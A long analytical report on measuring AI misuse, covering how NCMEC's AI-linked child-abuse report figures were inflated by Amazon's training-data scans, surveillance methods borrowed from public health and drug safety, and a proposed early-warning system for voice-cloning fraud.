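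The rise first became news in July 2025, when the New York Times published a figure of 485,000 AI-related reports in six months under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". Other outlets repeated the claim, and Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* (2025) described all 485,000 as reports of AI-generated material. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) then gave its own half-year comparison, a rise from 6,835 reports to 440,419.

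About 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon, and none of those involved AI-generated material. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) revealed the source of the reports on 29 January. Before training AI models on material from the public web, Amazon used an automatic tool to compare the files with a database of known abuse images of real children. The Star's reprint of the story, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the company deliberately set the tool to flag too much.

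Most of the files were not abuse material. In April, Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that staff had since reviewed the year's 1,098,047 reports from training data and confirmed only 4,376. Amazon retracted the rest. The scan's positive predictive value was therefore about 0.4 per cent, even though the tool rarely made a mistake. Amazon had scanned billions of items, and if that means at least two billion, the tool wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,800.

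The low threshold made sense for cleaning training data, because Amazon loses only one picture out of billions to a false match, but much less sense for reports to a child-protection agency. NCMEC told Bloomberg that it could do nothing with the reports because Amazon gave almost no information about where the files came from.

According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the New York Times corrected its story after a day, but only to say that the figure included attempts to create material as well as finished material. Most of the reports involved neither. The misunderstanding lasted six months, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the story.

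### The misuse that remained

At least some of the rise was real. In March 2026, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* set Amazon's reports aside and sorted the rest by what had happened. The estimated size of the problem depends on which of those remaining reports an analyst counts.

| What counts as a case | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Any report with a link to generative AI | 1.5 million |
| The same, without Amazon's training-data scans | about 400,000 |
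| A user possessed, made or tried to make AI abuse material, or used AI on an existing abuse file | more than 182,000 |
| The same, without the existing files submitted with no text prompt | more than 37,000 |
| A user made or possessed AI abuse material | more than 7,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a figure of 182,000 reports. About 145,000 of them concern people who used AI to "engage or alter" an abuse file without typing a prompt, some of whom may only have uploaded a file. This is still serious misuse of an AI service, but it is different from the surge in new images that headlines described.

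Some of the corrections went too far. The day after Bloomberg's story, Pfefferkorn updated her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* to welcome the news that reports of AI-generated material were "very low-volume". She relied partly on an NCMEC official's remark that other companies had submitted very small volumes of AI-related reports. That remark is hard to reconcile with the breakdown NCMEC published two months later, unless the official meant only reports about training data. Pfefferkorn's conclusion is easier to defend if only finished AI imagery counts.

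Companies also failed to label much of the AI-generated material they reported, so their labels both missed cases and raised false alarms. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, mainstream platforms report the abuse material they discover without systematically trying to determine whether it is AI-generated.

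Misuse probably increased in 2025, but these reports don't show by how much. NCMEC's page has no equivalent breakdown for 2024. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the box on all of them, they made up nearly half of the 67,000.

Counts by trained analysts are smaller but easier to interpret. Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) covers 8,029 images and videos that the British charity's staff judged in 2025 to be AI-generated and to show realistic abuse. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40 per cent in that headline compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate nearly tripled. Some of the increase could come from analysts searching harder or receiving more tips.

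NCMEC has since revised *Generative AI (GAI)*, which now gives "more than 400,000" reports for 2025 and doesn't mention Amazon. The revision also raises the number of reports in which AI's role is unknown from 133,000 to 200,000 without explanation, although the categories now add up to roughly the new total.

Childlight, a child-safety institute, compared the new total with the 4,700 reports of 2023 and calculated a rise of more than 8,400 per cent. It also cautioned that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) explained that the number of reports is not the number of victims and that AI's role in half of the reports is unknown. The headline of IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) nevertheless presented the figure as a rise in abuse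 reports "with children targeted through fake images".

### What the form should have asked

The checkbox had no workable case definition. Under NCMEC's technical instructions, ticking it for a file meant that the content was believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for several other reasons. Some reports concerned text requests for abuse material, and others concerned real photographs uploaded to a chatbot. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had described this ambiguity in May 2025, two months before the first headlines. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) repeated the warning in August.

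Three short questions would have separated most of these cases:

- Did AI create or alter the material? (Yes, no or unknown.)
- Where did the company find it? (In a user's upload, a model's output or training data.)
- Has a person looked at it?

Amazon's reports would then have appeared as unreviewed matches in training data. Companies need to be able to answer "unknown", because a company that has to guess will report a number that looks more certain than it is.

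Legislators could easily make the definition worse. The STOP CSAM Act, a proposed US law, would require companies to indicate whether material was made or altered with software or any other "technological means". Techdirt points out that this would seem to cover a real photograph that someone had brightened. Nearly every digital image might qualify, so the answer would not help identify material made with AI.

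A better reporting form helps only if companies fill it in. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was starting to modernise its reporting system, which would take several years, but that the organisation depended on what companies chose to supply. The form already had a space for explanations, and Amazon had not sent the files in question.

A simpler check, available from the start, was to ask Amazon why its reports had increased so much. Pfefferkorn calculates that Amazon's AI division went from 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. When one organisation accounts for 78 per cent of a national total, an analyst should ask it what changed before treating the total as a trend. It isn't clear whether NCMEC asked, but NCMEC said it had learned of the false matches only in January 2026.

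### Finding a story that has no category

A clear case definition helps to count a known harm, but nobody can write one for a harm that nobody has imagined. The table lists methods that don't require a case definition.

| Method | What it needs | Tried on AI misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering free text | Dated complaints in people's own words, and staff who can judge clusters | Apparently not with MUSES, the system described below, though Anthropic's Clio groups chatbot conversations in a related way |
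| Disproportionality analysis | Thousands of reports, sorted consistently by product and type of harm | Apparently not |
| Near-miss reports | People who notice failed attempts and have a reason to describe them | Only in part, since federal guidance covers agents that exceed their instructions |

Broad categories can hide a new harm. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 complaints a week, spread evenly over 2,000 different scam stories, and a new scam adds 20. The weekly total normally varies by about 45, so nobody would notice the increase. But 20 complaints about the same new scam would stand out if a program grouped them by story. An alarm set at eight complaints per story would go off by chance only about once a year across all 2,000 stories. Narrow groups therefore don't have to produce many false alarms, provided the threshold is strict and people complain independently of one another,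 which they would not do after a news report about one of the scams.

MUSES, which Nobles and colleagues developed with New York's health department, forms such groups from the short phrases that describe emergency patients' complaints. It works as follows:

1. The program learns 25 "topics" from past visits. A topic is a set of words that tend to appear together, such as "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea".
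2. It learns another 25 topics from the latest visits, choosing them to be as different as possible from the old ones.
3. It searches for groups of patients who share a new topic and arrived within one to three hours of each other. A group can cover one hospital or all of them, and a particular age range or sex.
4. It compares the size of each group with the number expected and ranks the groups by how unusual they are. A further test allows for the huge number of groups it has searched.

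One morning in November 2014, nine people went to the same hospital within 17 minutes because they had drunk tainted coffee. Neill's *Pre-syndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* shows their records, nearly all of which read "drank tainted coffee" or "ingested tainted coffee". None mentions a symptom, so a program that counted cases of vomiting would have missed the whole group. The program MUSES found the group when researchers ran it on old data.

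Much of the work is cleaning the text. Neill lists 60 variants of "vomit" and "vomiting" that each appeared more than 15 times in New York's records. Without corrections, a program looking for new words would keep flagging misspellings of familiar ones.

### How MUSES did in New York

Nobles and colleagues compared MUSES with a program that looks for unusual single words, using data from 28 million emergency visits to 53 hospitals between 2010 and 2016. Health department staff rated the 500 strongest clusters from each program without knowing which had found them. They judged 64 per cent of MUSES's clusters to be meaningful, against 49 per cent of the other program's.

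The standard for "meaningful" was low enough to include car accidents. Among MUSES's 200 strongest clusters, staff considered only 26 highly relevant to public health, such as possible meningitis. Another 102 were real but not useful to the department, and the other 72 were not meaningful. The word-based program found 17 highly relevant clusters in its top 200.

In a second test, staff reviewed the five strongest clusters for every day over about nine months and marked which kinds to monitor or ignore. A version of MUSES that learned from these marks found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for a version that did not. It also showed staff only three clusters like those they had already dismissed, compared with 78 for the other version.

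The two tests illustrate the trade-off between missed events and false alarms. Over six years, 13 per cent of the top 200 clusters were highly relevant, or about four a year. With the same version of the program, reviewing five clusters a day turned up 32 highly relevant ones in nine months, but staff had to look at about 1,330 clusters, so the share fell to about 2 per cent. Feedback raised that share to nearly 4 per cent. This may be acceptable, because Nobles and colleagues expect the daily review to take only a few minutes unless a cluster needs investigation.

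Neither test shows how many events MUSES missed. Staff rated the clusters it found, but nobody compared them with an independent list of outbreaks. Balter and colleagues made that comparison for New York's older system, and it exposed the system's weakness. Nobles and colleagues themselves warn against treating the absence of a cluster as evidence that nothing is happening.

When the researchers ran the program on data from March to June 2020, at least 30 of the 33 strongest clusters were related to COVID-19. But the earliest of these dates from 17 or 18 March, more than two weeks after the city confirmed its first case. Weaker clusters may have appeared earlier, since the published list includes only the strongest from the whole four months. COVID-19 was also a hard test because most patients complained of coughs and fevers, as influenza patients do.

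AI misuse could present the same difficulty. A victim of a voice-cloning scam may write "my grandson called from jail and needed bail", which victims of the older scam also wrote. MUSES would probably put both complaints in an existing topic. It should do better with a new story, such as a fake refund from a company that criminals have not impersonated before. Fraud complaints may arrive more slowly than hospital records, so an agency would need to search over days or weeks instead of hours.

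The Machine Learning for Good Laboratory's *Pre-Syndromic Surveillance* offers the program's code for free, so an agency with a few years of complaints could test it cheaply. Anthropic's Clio has helped find a network of spam accounts, but we can't tell from one success how many useless groups analysts had to read.

### Borrowing from drug safety

Drug regulators receive reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many people took each drug. They use disproportionality analysis to find drugs that appear unusually often with a particular side effect. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

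**PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]**

For fraud, a payment app could replace the drug, and a scam story could replace the side effect. The table uses invented numbers, with the letters from the formula in brackets.

| | Fake-relative scam | Other scams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim paid through App A | 30 (a) | 970 (b) | 1,000 |
| Victim paid another way | 190 (c) | 18,810 (d) | 19,000 |

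The scam makes up 3 per cent of complaints involving App A and 1 per cent of the rest, so the PRR is 3. A common rule in drug safety requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test showing that chance is an unlikely explanation. This example passes easily, so an investigator might then ask whether criminals have found a weakness in the app.

The ratio is useful because some changes that distort raw counts cancel out. If App A doubles its customers and all complaints about it double, the PRR is still 3. The same is true if publicity doubles every kind of complaint.

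Publicity about one scam, however, can distort the PRR. Suppose a news story prompts another 380 victims of fake relatives to complain, all of whom paid in other ways. The scam now makes up 2.9 per cent of the other complaints, and the PRR falls to about 1, although nothing has improved at App A. Drug-safety specialists call this masking. The ratio can also rise without any new victims. If App A stops half of its other fraud, the 30 complaints become a larger share of its total, and the PRR roughly doubles.

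Disproportionality analysis can reveal an unfamiliar combination of familiar things, but only if each thing already has a category. It also brings back the problem of too many comparisons. Fifty payment methods and 100 stories make 5,000 pairs, so a 2 per cent error rate would produce about 100 false signals each time the analysis ran. The AI Incident Database is far too small for this, since most pairs would have no reports. The FBI receives about a million complaints a year, which would be enough if it sorted them consistently. Proposed adverse-event reporting for AI could eventually create another suitable collection.

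### Learning from failed attempts

Even a few near-miss reports can be useful. Aviation has relied on such reports for decades. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and prompt reporting usually protects them from a penalty if the mistake was unintentional.

A bank could ask its staff to write two or three sentences whenever they stop a payment for a reason that the standard categories don't cover. The form should ask what the customer had been told and what seemed odd. It shouldn't ask whether AI was involved, since staff would have to guess, as the companies filling in NCMEC's form often did. Someone with experience of fraud would read the replies each week and call the staff member who wrote about anything new.

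The number of reported near misses would be a poor measure of how many occur, because it depends on how willing staff are to write them down. False alarms should still be easy to handle, since reading an uninteresting report takes a minute and no customer has to be told about it.

These reports would miss any scam convincing enough to fool both the customer and the clerk, because staff can describe only the attempts they notice. The first record of such a scam would be a complaint from someone who had already lost money.

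## Who acts on a warning?

In England, analysts check alarms about unusual illness every working day. The few that look serious go to a senior epidemiologist, who can alert the colleagues responsible for controlling outbreaks. Most AI misuse has no comparable process for acting on alarms. Advertising platforms, banks and AI companies could often stop the misuse, but the organisations that collect the evidence generally can't make them act.

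### From an alarm to a decision

England's detection program produces about 100 alarms a day. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) describes what staff do with them, using the health agency's records of 67,505 alarms from August 2013 to October 2015. An analyst scores each alarm from 0 to 3 on four questions. If the total is high enough, the analyst usually passes the alarm to a consultant epidemiologist, who considers four more questions. The last column of the table suggests equivalents for a bank that notices a rise in calls about people posing as relatives.

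| Who asks | Question about illness | Possible question about fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | How large is the excess? | How far are calls above their usual number? |
| Analyst | Is this a repeat of a recent alarm? | Did the bank see the same rise last week? |
| Analyst | Do several data systems show it? | Do other banks or telephone companies see it? |
| Analyst | Does it run against the national trend? | Are calls rising here but not elsewhere? |
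| Epidemiologist | Is it unusual for the season? | Does this scam rise every December? |
| Epidemiologist | Do the cases cluster in one place? | Do the victims live in one area? |
| Epidemiologist | Does it affect one age group? | Are most of the victims over 70? |
| Epidemiologist | Are patients more seriously ill than usual? | Are the losses larger than usual? |

The epidemiologist then decides whether to alert colleagues, keep monitoring or take no action, and the agency keeps a record for audit. Of the 67,505 alarms, 62 led to an alert (about two a month) and 380 led to monitoring.

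Alerts therefore followed only about 0.1 per cent of alarms, well below the 0.8 per cent that Colón-González and colleagues report as leading to public-health action. Including "monitor" decisions raises the share to about 0.7 per cent, so the gap probably comes mainly from different definitions of action.

The scores influence the decision but don't determine it. Alarms that led to an alert averaged 6.8 out of 12 on the analyst's questions, and those that led to no action averaged 5.0. When Lake and colleagues trained a simple program on the records, it correctly classified only 32 of the 62 alerts and would have dismissed eight of the 62 altogether. They infer that epidemiologists use information that isn't on the form, such as their knowledge of wider threats. Analysts also added roughly 70 events, for example because a chart that had triggered no alarm looked odd.

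The records end with the decision, so they don't show whether an alert was correct or what colleagues did about it. Without a record of outcomes, an agency can't learn which alerts were worth its time. New York's records were even less complete because staff there wrote up few of their investigations.

### Why staff keep using a system, or stop

Health agencies often follow a strict routine during a major event. For the Rugby World Cup in New South Wales, an epidemiologist first compared each signal with past years to see whether the season explained it, then looked at the patients' ages and how ill they were. Only signals that still seemed worrying went to the tournament's health committee or another authority, according to *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system*. *Multisource surveillance conducted by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government* reports that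 during the Tokyo Olympics, the city stopped accepting data at 15:00 each day and assessed the results in a daily video conference with Japan's infectious-disease institute.

Everyday practice is less consistent. *The use of syndromic surveillance for decision-making during the H1N1 pandemic*, a study of health departments in Ontario, found response protocols for only eight of the systems used during the pandemic, 36 per cent of those with data on this point. A department with no protocol for a system could receive an alarm before agreeing how to respond.

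A protocol helps only if staff follow it. In a Canadian trial, *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response*, local agencies with a standard protocol looked for other explanations for 24 per cent of their alerts, compared with 8 per cent at agencies without one. But the improvement came from agencies serving large populations, and by the second year the difference had largely disappeared.

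Sometimes there are too few people to check the warnings. Lubogo, Karanja and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the electronic Early Warning and Response Network (EWARN) system*, examined Somalia's disease-alert network, which operates amid armed conflict and in districts that aid workers often can't reach. From 2017 to 2020 it produced 65,580 alerts, and staff verified 9 per cent of them. Of 792 alerts that they investigated, 112 were real. These totals are rough, since the published counts for 2018 and 2019 are almost identical, perhaps because of a copying error. Nobody knows how many of the unverified alerts were real. A more sensitive detection program would only have added to the alerts waiting to be verified.

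Smith, Elliot and colleagues (2019), in *Syndromic surveillance: two decades experience of sustainable systems*, attribute the survival of England's system mainly to working relationships. The surveillance team belongs to the organisation that responds to outbreaks, so it doesn't have to persuade a separate body to act. During planning for the 2012 Olympics, the leaders of the health response stressed that a long list of statistical alarms would be little help to a busy incident director, so the agency introduced its scoring procedure.

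The English team also depends on health services that supply data voluntarily and often for free. It meets them regularly, tells them how it uses the data and doesn't ask their staff to record anything extra. Smith and colleagues warn that one breach of trust could disable a system. Banks would probably be warier of sharing data than hospitals are, because figures on fraud could embarrass them in front of customers.

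These are the views of people who commissioned, ran and used the system, so they may be generous. But they fit the history in *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol*, which reports that syndromic surveillance in England struggled at first to attract money and support. Confidence grew as officials used it in major incidents, such as the explosion and fire at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005. Officials already knew about the fire but needed to find out whether the smoke was making people ill, so the system earned trust by tracking a known event rather than discovering a new one.

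### BioWatch

BioWatch, a programme run by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), samples the air in American cities for germs that an attacker might release. It has not yet been tested by a real attack. After a positive result, a mayor might have to choose between the risk of closing a railway station unnecessarily and the risk of leaving people exposed to anthrax.

DHS spent six years and $61 million developing a third version of BioWatch, then cancelled it as unworkable and unaffordable, according to Federal News Network. Chris Currie of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, said the cancellation raised new questions about the version already in use. GAO later advised DHS to reliably establish what that version could do before upgrading it.

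Another attempted upgrade was prone to false alarms because the proposed sensors could not distinguish pollen or dust from dangerous agents, according to GAO's *Biodefense*. DHS then planned to combine the sensors with machine learning, but Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that it paused this project too, pending an assessment of its capabilities.

Sources disagree about whether the version in use raises false alarms. In a statement quoted by Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, DHS denied that it was prone to them and said that laboratories had run more than 7 million tests without a false positive. The two sides may mean different things by "false alarm". If a laboratory correctly identifies a bacterium that also lives in the local soil, the test result is right, but a mayor who had closed a station because of it would still call it a false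 alarm, since there was no attack.

Local officials also need practice in making that choice. DHS's inspector general found that BioWatch no longer held routine large-scale exercises where it operated, according to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Identifies Shortcomings In DHS Bio-Threat Detection Program*. The inspector general also criticised gaps in coverage and the limited range of threats the equipment could detect.

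The auditors' doubts are clear, but the effect on city officials' confidence is harder to measure. False alarms probably explain only part of the auditors' doubts, since GAO's main objection was that nobody had established what the system could detect. In July 2026, DHS was still offering $35 million in grants for the programme.

### How a blog post became a study

AI misuse has had the opposite problem, because a striking claim can reach the public before anyone has assessed it. For example, on 2 February 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post about deepfake fraud, Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The Guardian called it a "study" four days later, but it was a summary of 108 new entries, and the phrase "a default business model" came from one of its headings. On 9 February TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) repeated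 the claim and credited the database with the study.

Atherton's post groups the new entries by theme and calls them a snapshot, not a study. It doesn't estimate how common deepfake fraud is or compare it with fraud without deepfakes, so it can't show that deepfakes have become the default. Judging by their titles, roughly a quarter of the 108 entries concern fraud with deepfakes or cloned voices. At least four of those cases date from 2023 or 2024, though the database added them only recently.

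Atherton's reading of the cases may well be right. The same kind of advertisement, with a familiar politician or celebrity recommending an investment, appeared in Thailand, Sweden, Australia, Greece and several other countries. A health agency would treat a pattern like this as a good reason to investigate. It would then check whether other data showed the same pattern, and someone would have to approve the wording of a public warning. The database had no such steps between noticing the pattern and publishing the headline, and the newspapers did not add any.

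### Could anyone have stopped the deepfakes?

Abraham and colleagues argue that a correct warning about deepfakes would have achieved little, because nobody could act on it. They contrast this with self-driving cars. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its self-driving operations, federal investigators examined the crash and several states tightened their rules. A few companies ran all the cars and needed government permits, so regulators knew whom to contact. But thousands of copies of deepfake programs had spread to anonymous users, and no regulator can recall those copies.

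The comparison is fair but limited. Uber was responding to a death, so its response doesn't show whether a company would take its cars off the road over an early warning, such as a rising line on a chart.

Abraham and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict their argument. They looked for changes in deepfake risk around 22 laws, company policies and other events, and found that their risk score fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020. If that is right, the platform, at least, could act. They reconcile the two by arguing that rules work when they apply to a service that many users depend on, such as a platform or a cloud-computing company, and that broad international agreements don't reach such services.

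The TikTok result is too weak to support either side, because a difference of one or two incidents could have produced it. The same method found that risk rose by 1.77 standard deviations after Facebook launched a competition to improve deepfake detection. Taken literally, this means the competition raised risk as much as TikTok's rules lowered it. More likely, both results are mostly noise.

Abraham and colleagues' other tests of company rules were no more encouraging. Risk rose by a full standard deviation around a group of early laws and platform bans that began in January 2020, a rise they attribute to an existing upward trend. The score barely moved after platforms began labelling AI-generated content in March 2024. The tests do not show that broad laws fail, either. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties did not apply until later, so there was little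 reason to expect an effect within the three months the test covered.

The frauds themselves provide the better argument that someone can act. According to their titles in Atherton's list, three investment scams used fake endorsements on Facebook, and another used one on YouTube. The criminals may be anonymous, but they need a platform to show the video and usually a bank or cryptocurrency exchange to move the money. Without a recall of the software, a platform can remove the advertisement and search for copies, and a bank can question customers who are about to pay the advertised company.

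Such responses are harder to enforce than a ban on a fleet of cars. A regulator can suspend a car company's permit, but it usually has less control over what an advertising platform removes and how quickly. It has even less control over sexual deepfakes that a teenager makes at home and sends to classmates, because no payment is involved and the messages may be private. Abraham and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger for these deepfakes than for fraud.

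### Would people use better figures?

Many people who work on AI risk say they want better information about which harms are growing. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 of them, 31 in video interviews and 11 in writing. They also surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultations. About 90 per cent of respondents rated the project's aims as needed or greatly needed. The researchers told them that each question would take one or two hours to analyse. Of the 44, 35 said they would have time to do it, and 42 said they would use results on a dashboard if they could trust them.

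These answers are weak evidence that people would later use the figures. People who agree to discuss a project on AI incidents are likely to be interested in the subject already. It is also easy to tell researchers that their work is needed, or to promise to spend two hours on an analysis without having to do it. A firmer test would be to publish the figures for six months and record who consulted them and what those people did differently afterwards.

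The sample also included few people who could act on a warning. Only four of the 44 respondents worked in government, and the government roles that Mengesha and colleagues list are advisers, researchers and a testing coordinator. Nine respondents worked in financial services, where a warning about fraud might be useful, and this group gave trend tracking the highest ratings.

Mengesha and colleagues say that respondents found it especially hard to know which risks were increasing, but the published figures appear to contradict this. On the printed scale, where 1 means "very hard" and 5 means "very easy", 23 of the 44 chose 4 or 5 and only 13 chose 1 or 2. The labels may be reversed. If they are correct, more people found the task easy than hard, and the case for a new service is weaker than it sounds.

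The interviews are more informative about how people would use the figures. Consultants wanted to use them to justify spending on AI governance, campaigners wanted to persuade decision-makers, and an EU policy adviser thought they could inform updates to the code of practice for general-purpose AI. They might also help insurers set prices. All of these uses require reliable annual trends, but hardly any would require a warning within days, so the interviews support a tracking service more than an early-warning system.

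### Which organisation should send the warning?

Four kinds of organisation could plausibly run such a system. The table compares them using British and American examples.

| Possible host | What it can see | What it can order | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security institute, such as Britain's | AI companies' models, largely by agreement | Very little | Part of government, and reliant on companies' cooperation |
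| Cyber agency, such as Britain's NCSC or America's CISA | Reports of attacks, and some intelligence | Mostly advice, though CISA can instruct federal agencies | Part of government, and in the NCSC's case part of an intelligence agency |
| Consumer-protection body, such as America's FTC | About 3 million fraud reports a year | It can sue many companies, but not banks | Led by political appointees |
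| Independent centre, such as a charity or university | Mostly what others choose to share | Nothing | Separate from government, but dependent on funders and data suppliers |

An AI security institute knows the most about what models can do. If banks reported a strange new scam, its staff could judge whether a current model made it possible. But its staff study models rather than complaints, so they would rarely be the first to notice that people were losing money.

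Cyber agencies already send warnings to readers who expect them. When the NCSC and the FBI described the attacks of autumn 2026, companies could fix known weaknesses without being ordered to. A cyber agency is the natural choice to issue warnings about intrusions, but it would be a poorer choice for cloned-voice calls to grandparents, which may not involve breaking into any computer.

For fraud, a consumer-protection body has the best combination of data and power. The FTC already reads complaints and can take companies to court. Its main weakness is that it has no authority over banks, which are often the last organisations able to stop a payment. It would need a financial regulator to share the work, or banks willing to act on its advice.

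An independent centre could combine data from all these bodies and publish findings that a government might prefer to delay. But it would have to persuade others to act, and England's experience suggests that surveillance works better inside an organisation that can respond. Independence may matter more for evaluating a system than for running it. DHS, for example, defended BioWatch's record, while outside auditors pressed the department to establish what the system could do.

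Giving an independent body a legal right to data would solve only part of the problem. American law requires online companies to report to NCMEC, a private charity, but NCMEC could still do nothing with Amazon's reports from training data.

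## How should a working system be built and tested?

An early-warning system for voice-cloning fraud should count every scam in which a caller poses as a relative or friend in trouble, whether or not the victim suspects AI. If it counted only complaints that mention AI, it might not raise an alarm until there were about 1,500 extra victims in one week. Weekly reports from banks could reduce that number to about 500, based on illustrative figures. Most parts of such a system exist in some form, but no agency appears to have combined them. An agency could test the idea cheaply by adding simulated victims to its past data.

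### The design

Voice-cloning fraud is a good first case because the criminal's story is easy to recognise, even though it doesn't cause the largest losses. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The figure appears in the report's chapter on AI, but it isn't clear whether all of these victims mentioned AI.

The table sets out an American system, which the FTC could run together with a financial regulator.

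| Part | Specification | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Among US adults who get a call from someone posing as a relative or friend in urgent trouble, how many send money each week? | A template for such questions. This wording is a proposal |
| Case definition | Possible, probable and confirmed cases, with alarms based on all of them | Proposal |
| Complaints | Weekly count of complaints that tell this story | The FBI and FTC hold the complaints. The weekly count is a proposal |
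| Bank reports | Weekly count of customers who report this story, and of payments that staff stopped | Banks hold some of the records. Sharing the counts is a proposal |
| Exposure | Monthly survey asking who has received such a call | Occasional fraud surveys. The monthly question is a proposal |
| Alarm rule | Count more than three standard deviations above the baseline | Routine in public health. Its use here is a proposal |
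| Review | An analyst checks each alarm within one working day | Routine in England's health agency. Proposal for fraud |
| Responses | Four levels, from phone calls to payment delays | Public alerts and payment freezes exist. The levels are a proposal |
| Ending a warning | Automatic expiry after four weeks unless staff renew it | Proposal |

The question follows the template Mengesha and colleagues designed to compare one year with the next. They point out that their method can't reveal a spike that rises and falls within a single period, so an early-warning system needs much shorter periods. The question doesn't mention AI because the system has to count cases before anyone has examined a recording.

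The case definition should cover impersonation of friends as well as relatives, in any kind of emergency. The FBI reports that criminals have begun to imitate other family members and close friends in new emergencies, so a definition limited to callers posing as jailed grandchildren would soon miss cases. Counting probable cases, in which the victim recognised the voice, would help show how much of the total involves voice cloning.

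Someone would have to read the complaints to produce the weekly count, because the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type and puts fake-relative scams in the same category as romance fraud. The "AI Related" label doesn't separate them either, since IC3 describes it as a tracking label that staff can add only after choosing a crime type.

A language model could do most of the reading. Mengesha and colleagues used one to decide which entries in an incident database matched their questions, then compared its decisions with those of human raters. The model's average agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.69 for self-driving cars and 0.81 for chatbots. People agreed with one another less, at 0.56 and 0.68. But the test was one run of one model on two questions, with at most four raters, and the researchers suspect one rater may have seen the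 model's answers. Staff should therefore check a sample of the model's decisions every week.

The baseline should use at least a year of weekly counts, adjusted for the number of banks reporting. A baseline built from only the previous seven weeks, like the seven-day baseline in the basic EARS method, would give a poor estimate of normal variation. Chance alone would then cause a false alarm about every 65 weeks, compared with about every 350 weeks if the agency knew the true baseline. Analysts should also investigate a handful of complaints that share an unfamiliar script, even if the total looks normal.

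### What should happen after an alarm

Responses should become more burdensome only as the evidence improves.

| Evidence | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, or several complaints with an unfamiliar script | Read the complaints, and phone a few victims and banks | Analyst |
| A second data stream shows the same rise, or the calls confirm a new script | Send the script privately to banks, telephone companies and voice-cloning services | Senior investigator |
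| New losses continue for another week | Advise the public to hang up and ring the relative on a known number | A named official at the agency |
| Losses still grow after the public warning | Ask banks to hold large first payments to new accounts for 24 hours | Financial regulator |

Victims may not trust a call from the agency. The FBI issued alerts in April and September 2025 about criminals who impersonated IC3 or copied its website. It also received 10,516 complaints about "recovery" scams, in which criminals offer to get back money the victim has already lost. An analyst who phones a victim should therefore offer a reference number and ask the victim to call back through the agency's published switchboard.

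Individual reports can lead to action well before a count does. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account while buying a property, and the FBI had the bank freeze the account. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the sending bank recalled it.

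The FBI tried to freeze payments in 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze 58 per cent of the money. The average theft in these incidents was about $300,000, so that rate may not apply to fake-relative scams. A bank may give a $5,000 payment less attention, and criminals can empty an account quickly.

A warning should expire after four weeks unless an official renews it, which should happen only if new losses remain above the baseline. Staff should count losses by date of payment, because the warning will prompt people to complain about older ones. They should also exclude the surge weeks from the future baseline and record whether the alarm was real, false or unresolved. Mengesha and colleagues caution that officials could use a reassuring label to justify doing nothing, so the closing notice should explain that cases have returned to their usual level, which may still be high.

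### The smallest surge it could detect

If complaints arrive independently, their standard deviation is roughly the square root of their average number. The smallest surge that would bring the expected count up to the alarm threshold is therefore

**extra victims = 3 × √(usual weekly count) ÷ share of victims who appear in the count**

Suppose an agency usually receives 40 complaints a week that mention AI, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average requires about 19 extra complaints. If 5 per cent of victims complain and a quarter of those mention AI, the count includes only 1.25 per cent of victims. It would then take about 1,500 extra victims in one week (19 ÷ 0.0125) to trigger the alarm. The usual 40 complaints represent 3,200 victims, so the number of victims would have to rise by nearly half.

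An extra 1,500 victims would give only a 50 per cent chance of an alarm, because the actual number of complaints could fall on either side of the threshold. A 90 per cent chance would require about 2,300 extra victims. If complaints normally vary twice as much as chance predicts, perhaps because of news coverage, even a 50 per cent chance would require 3,000.

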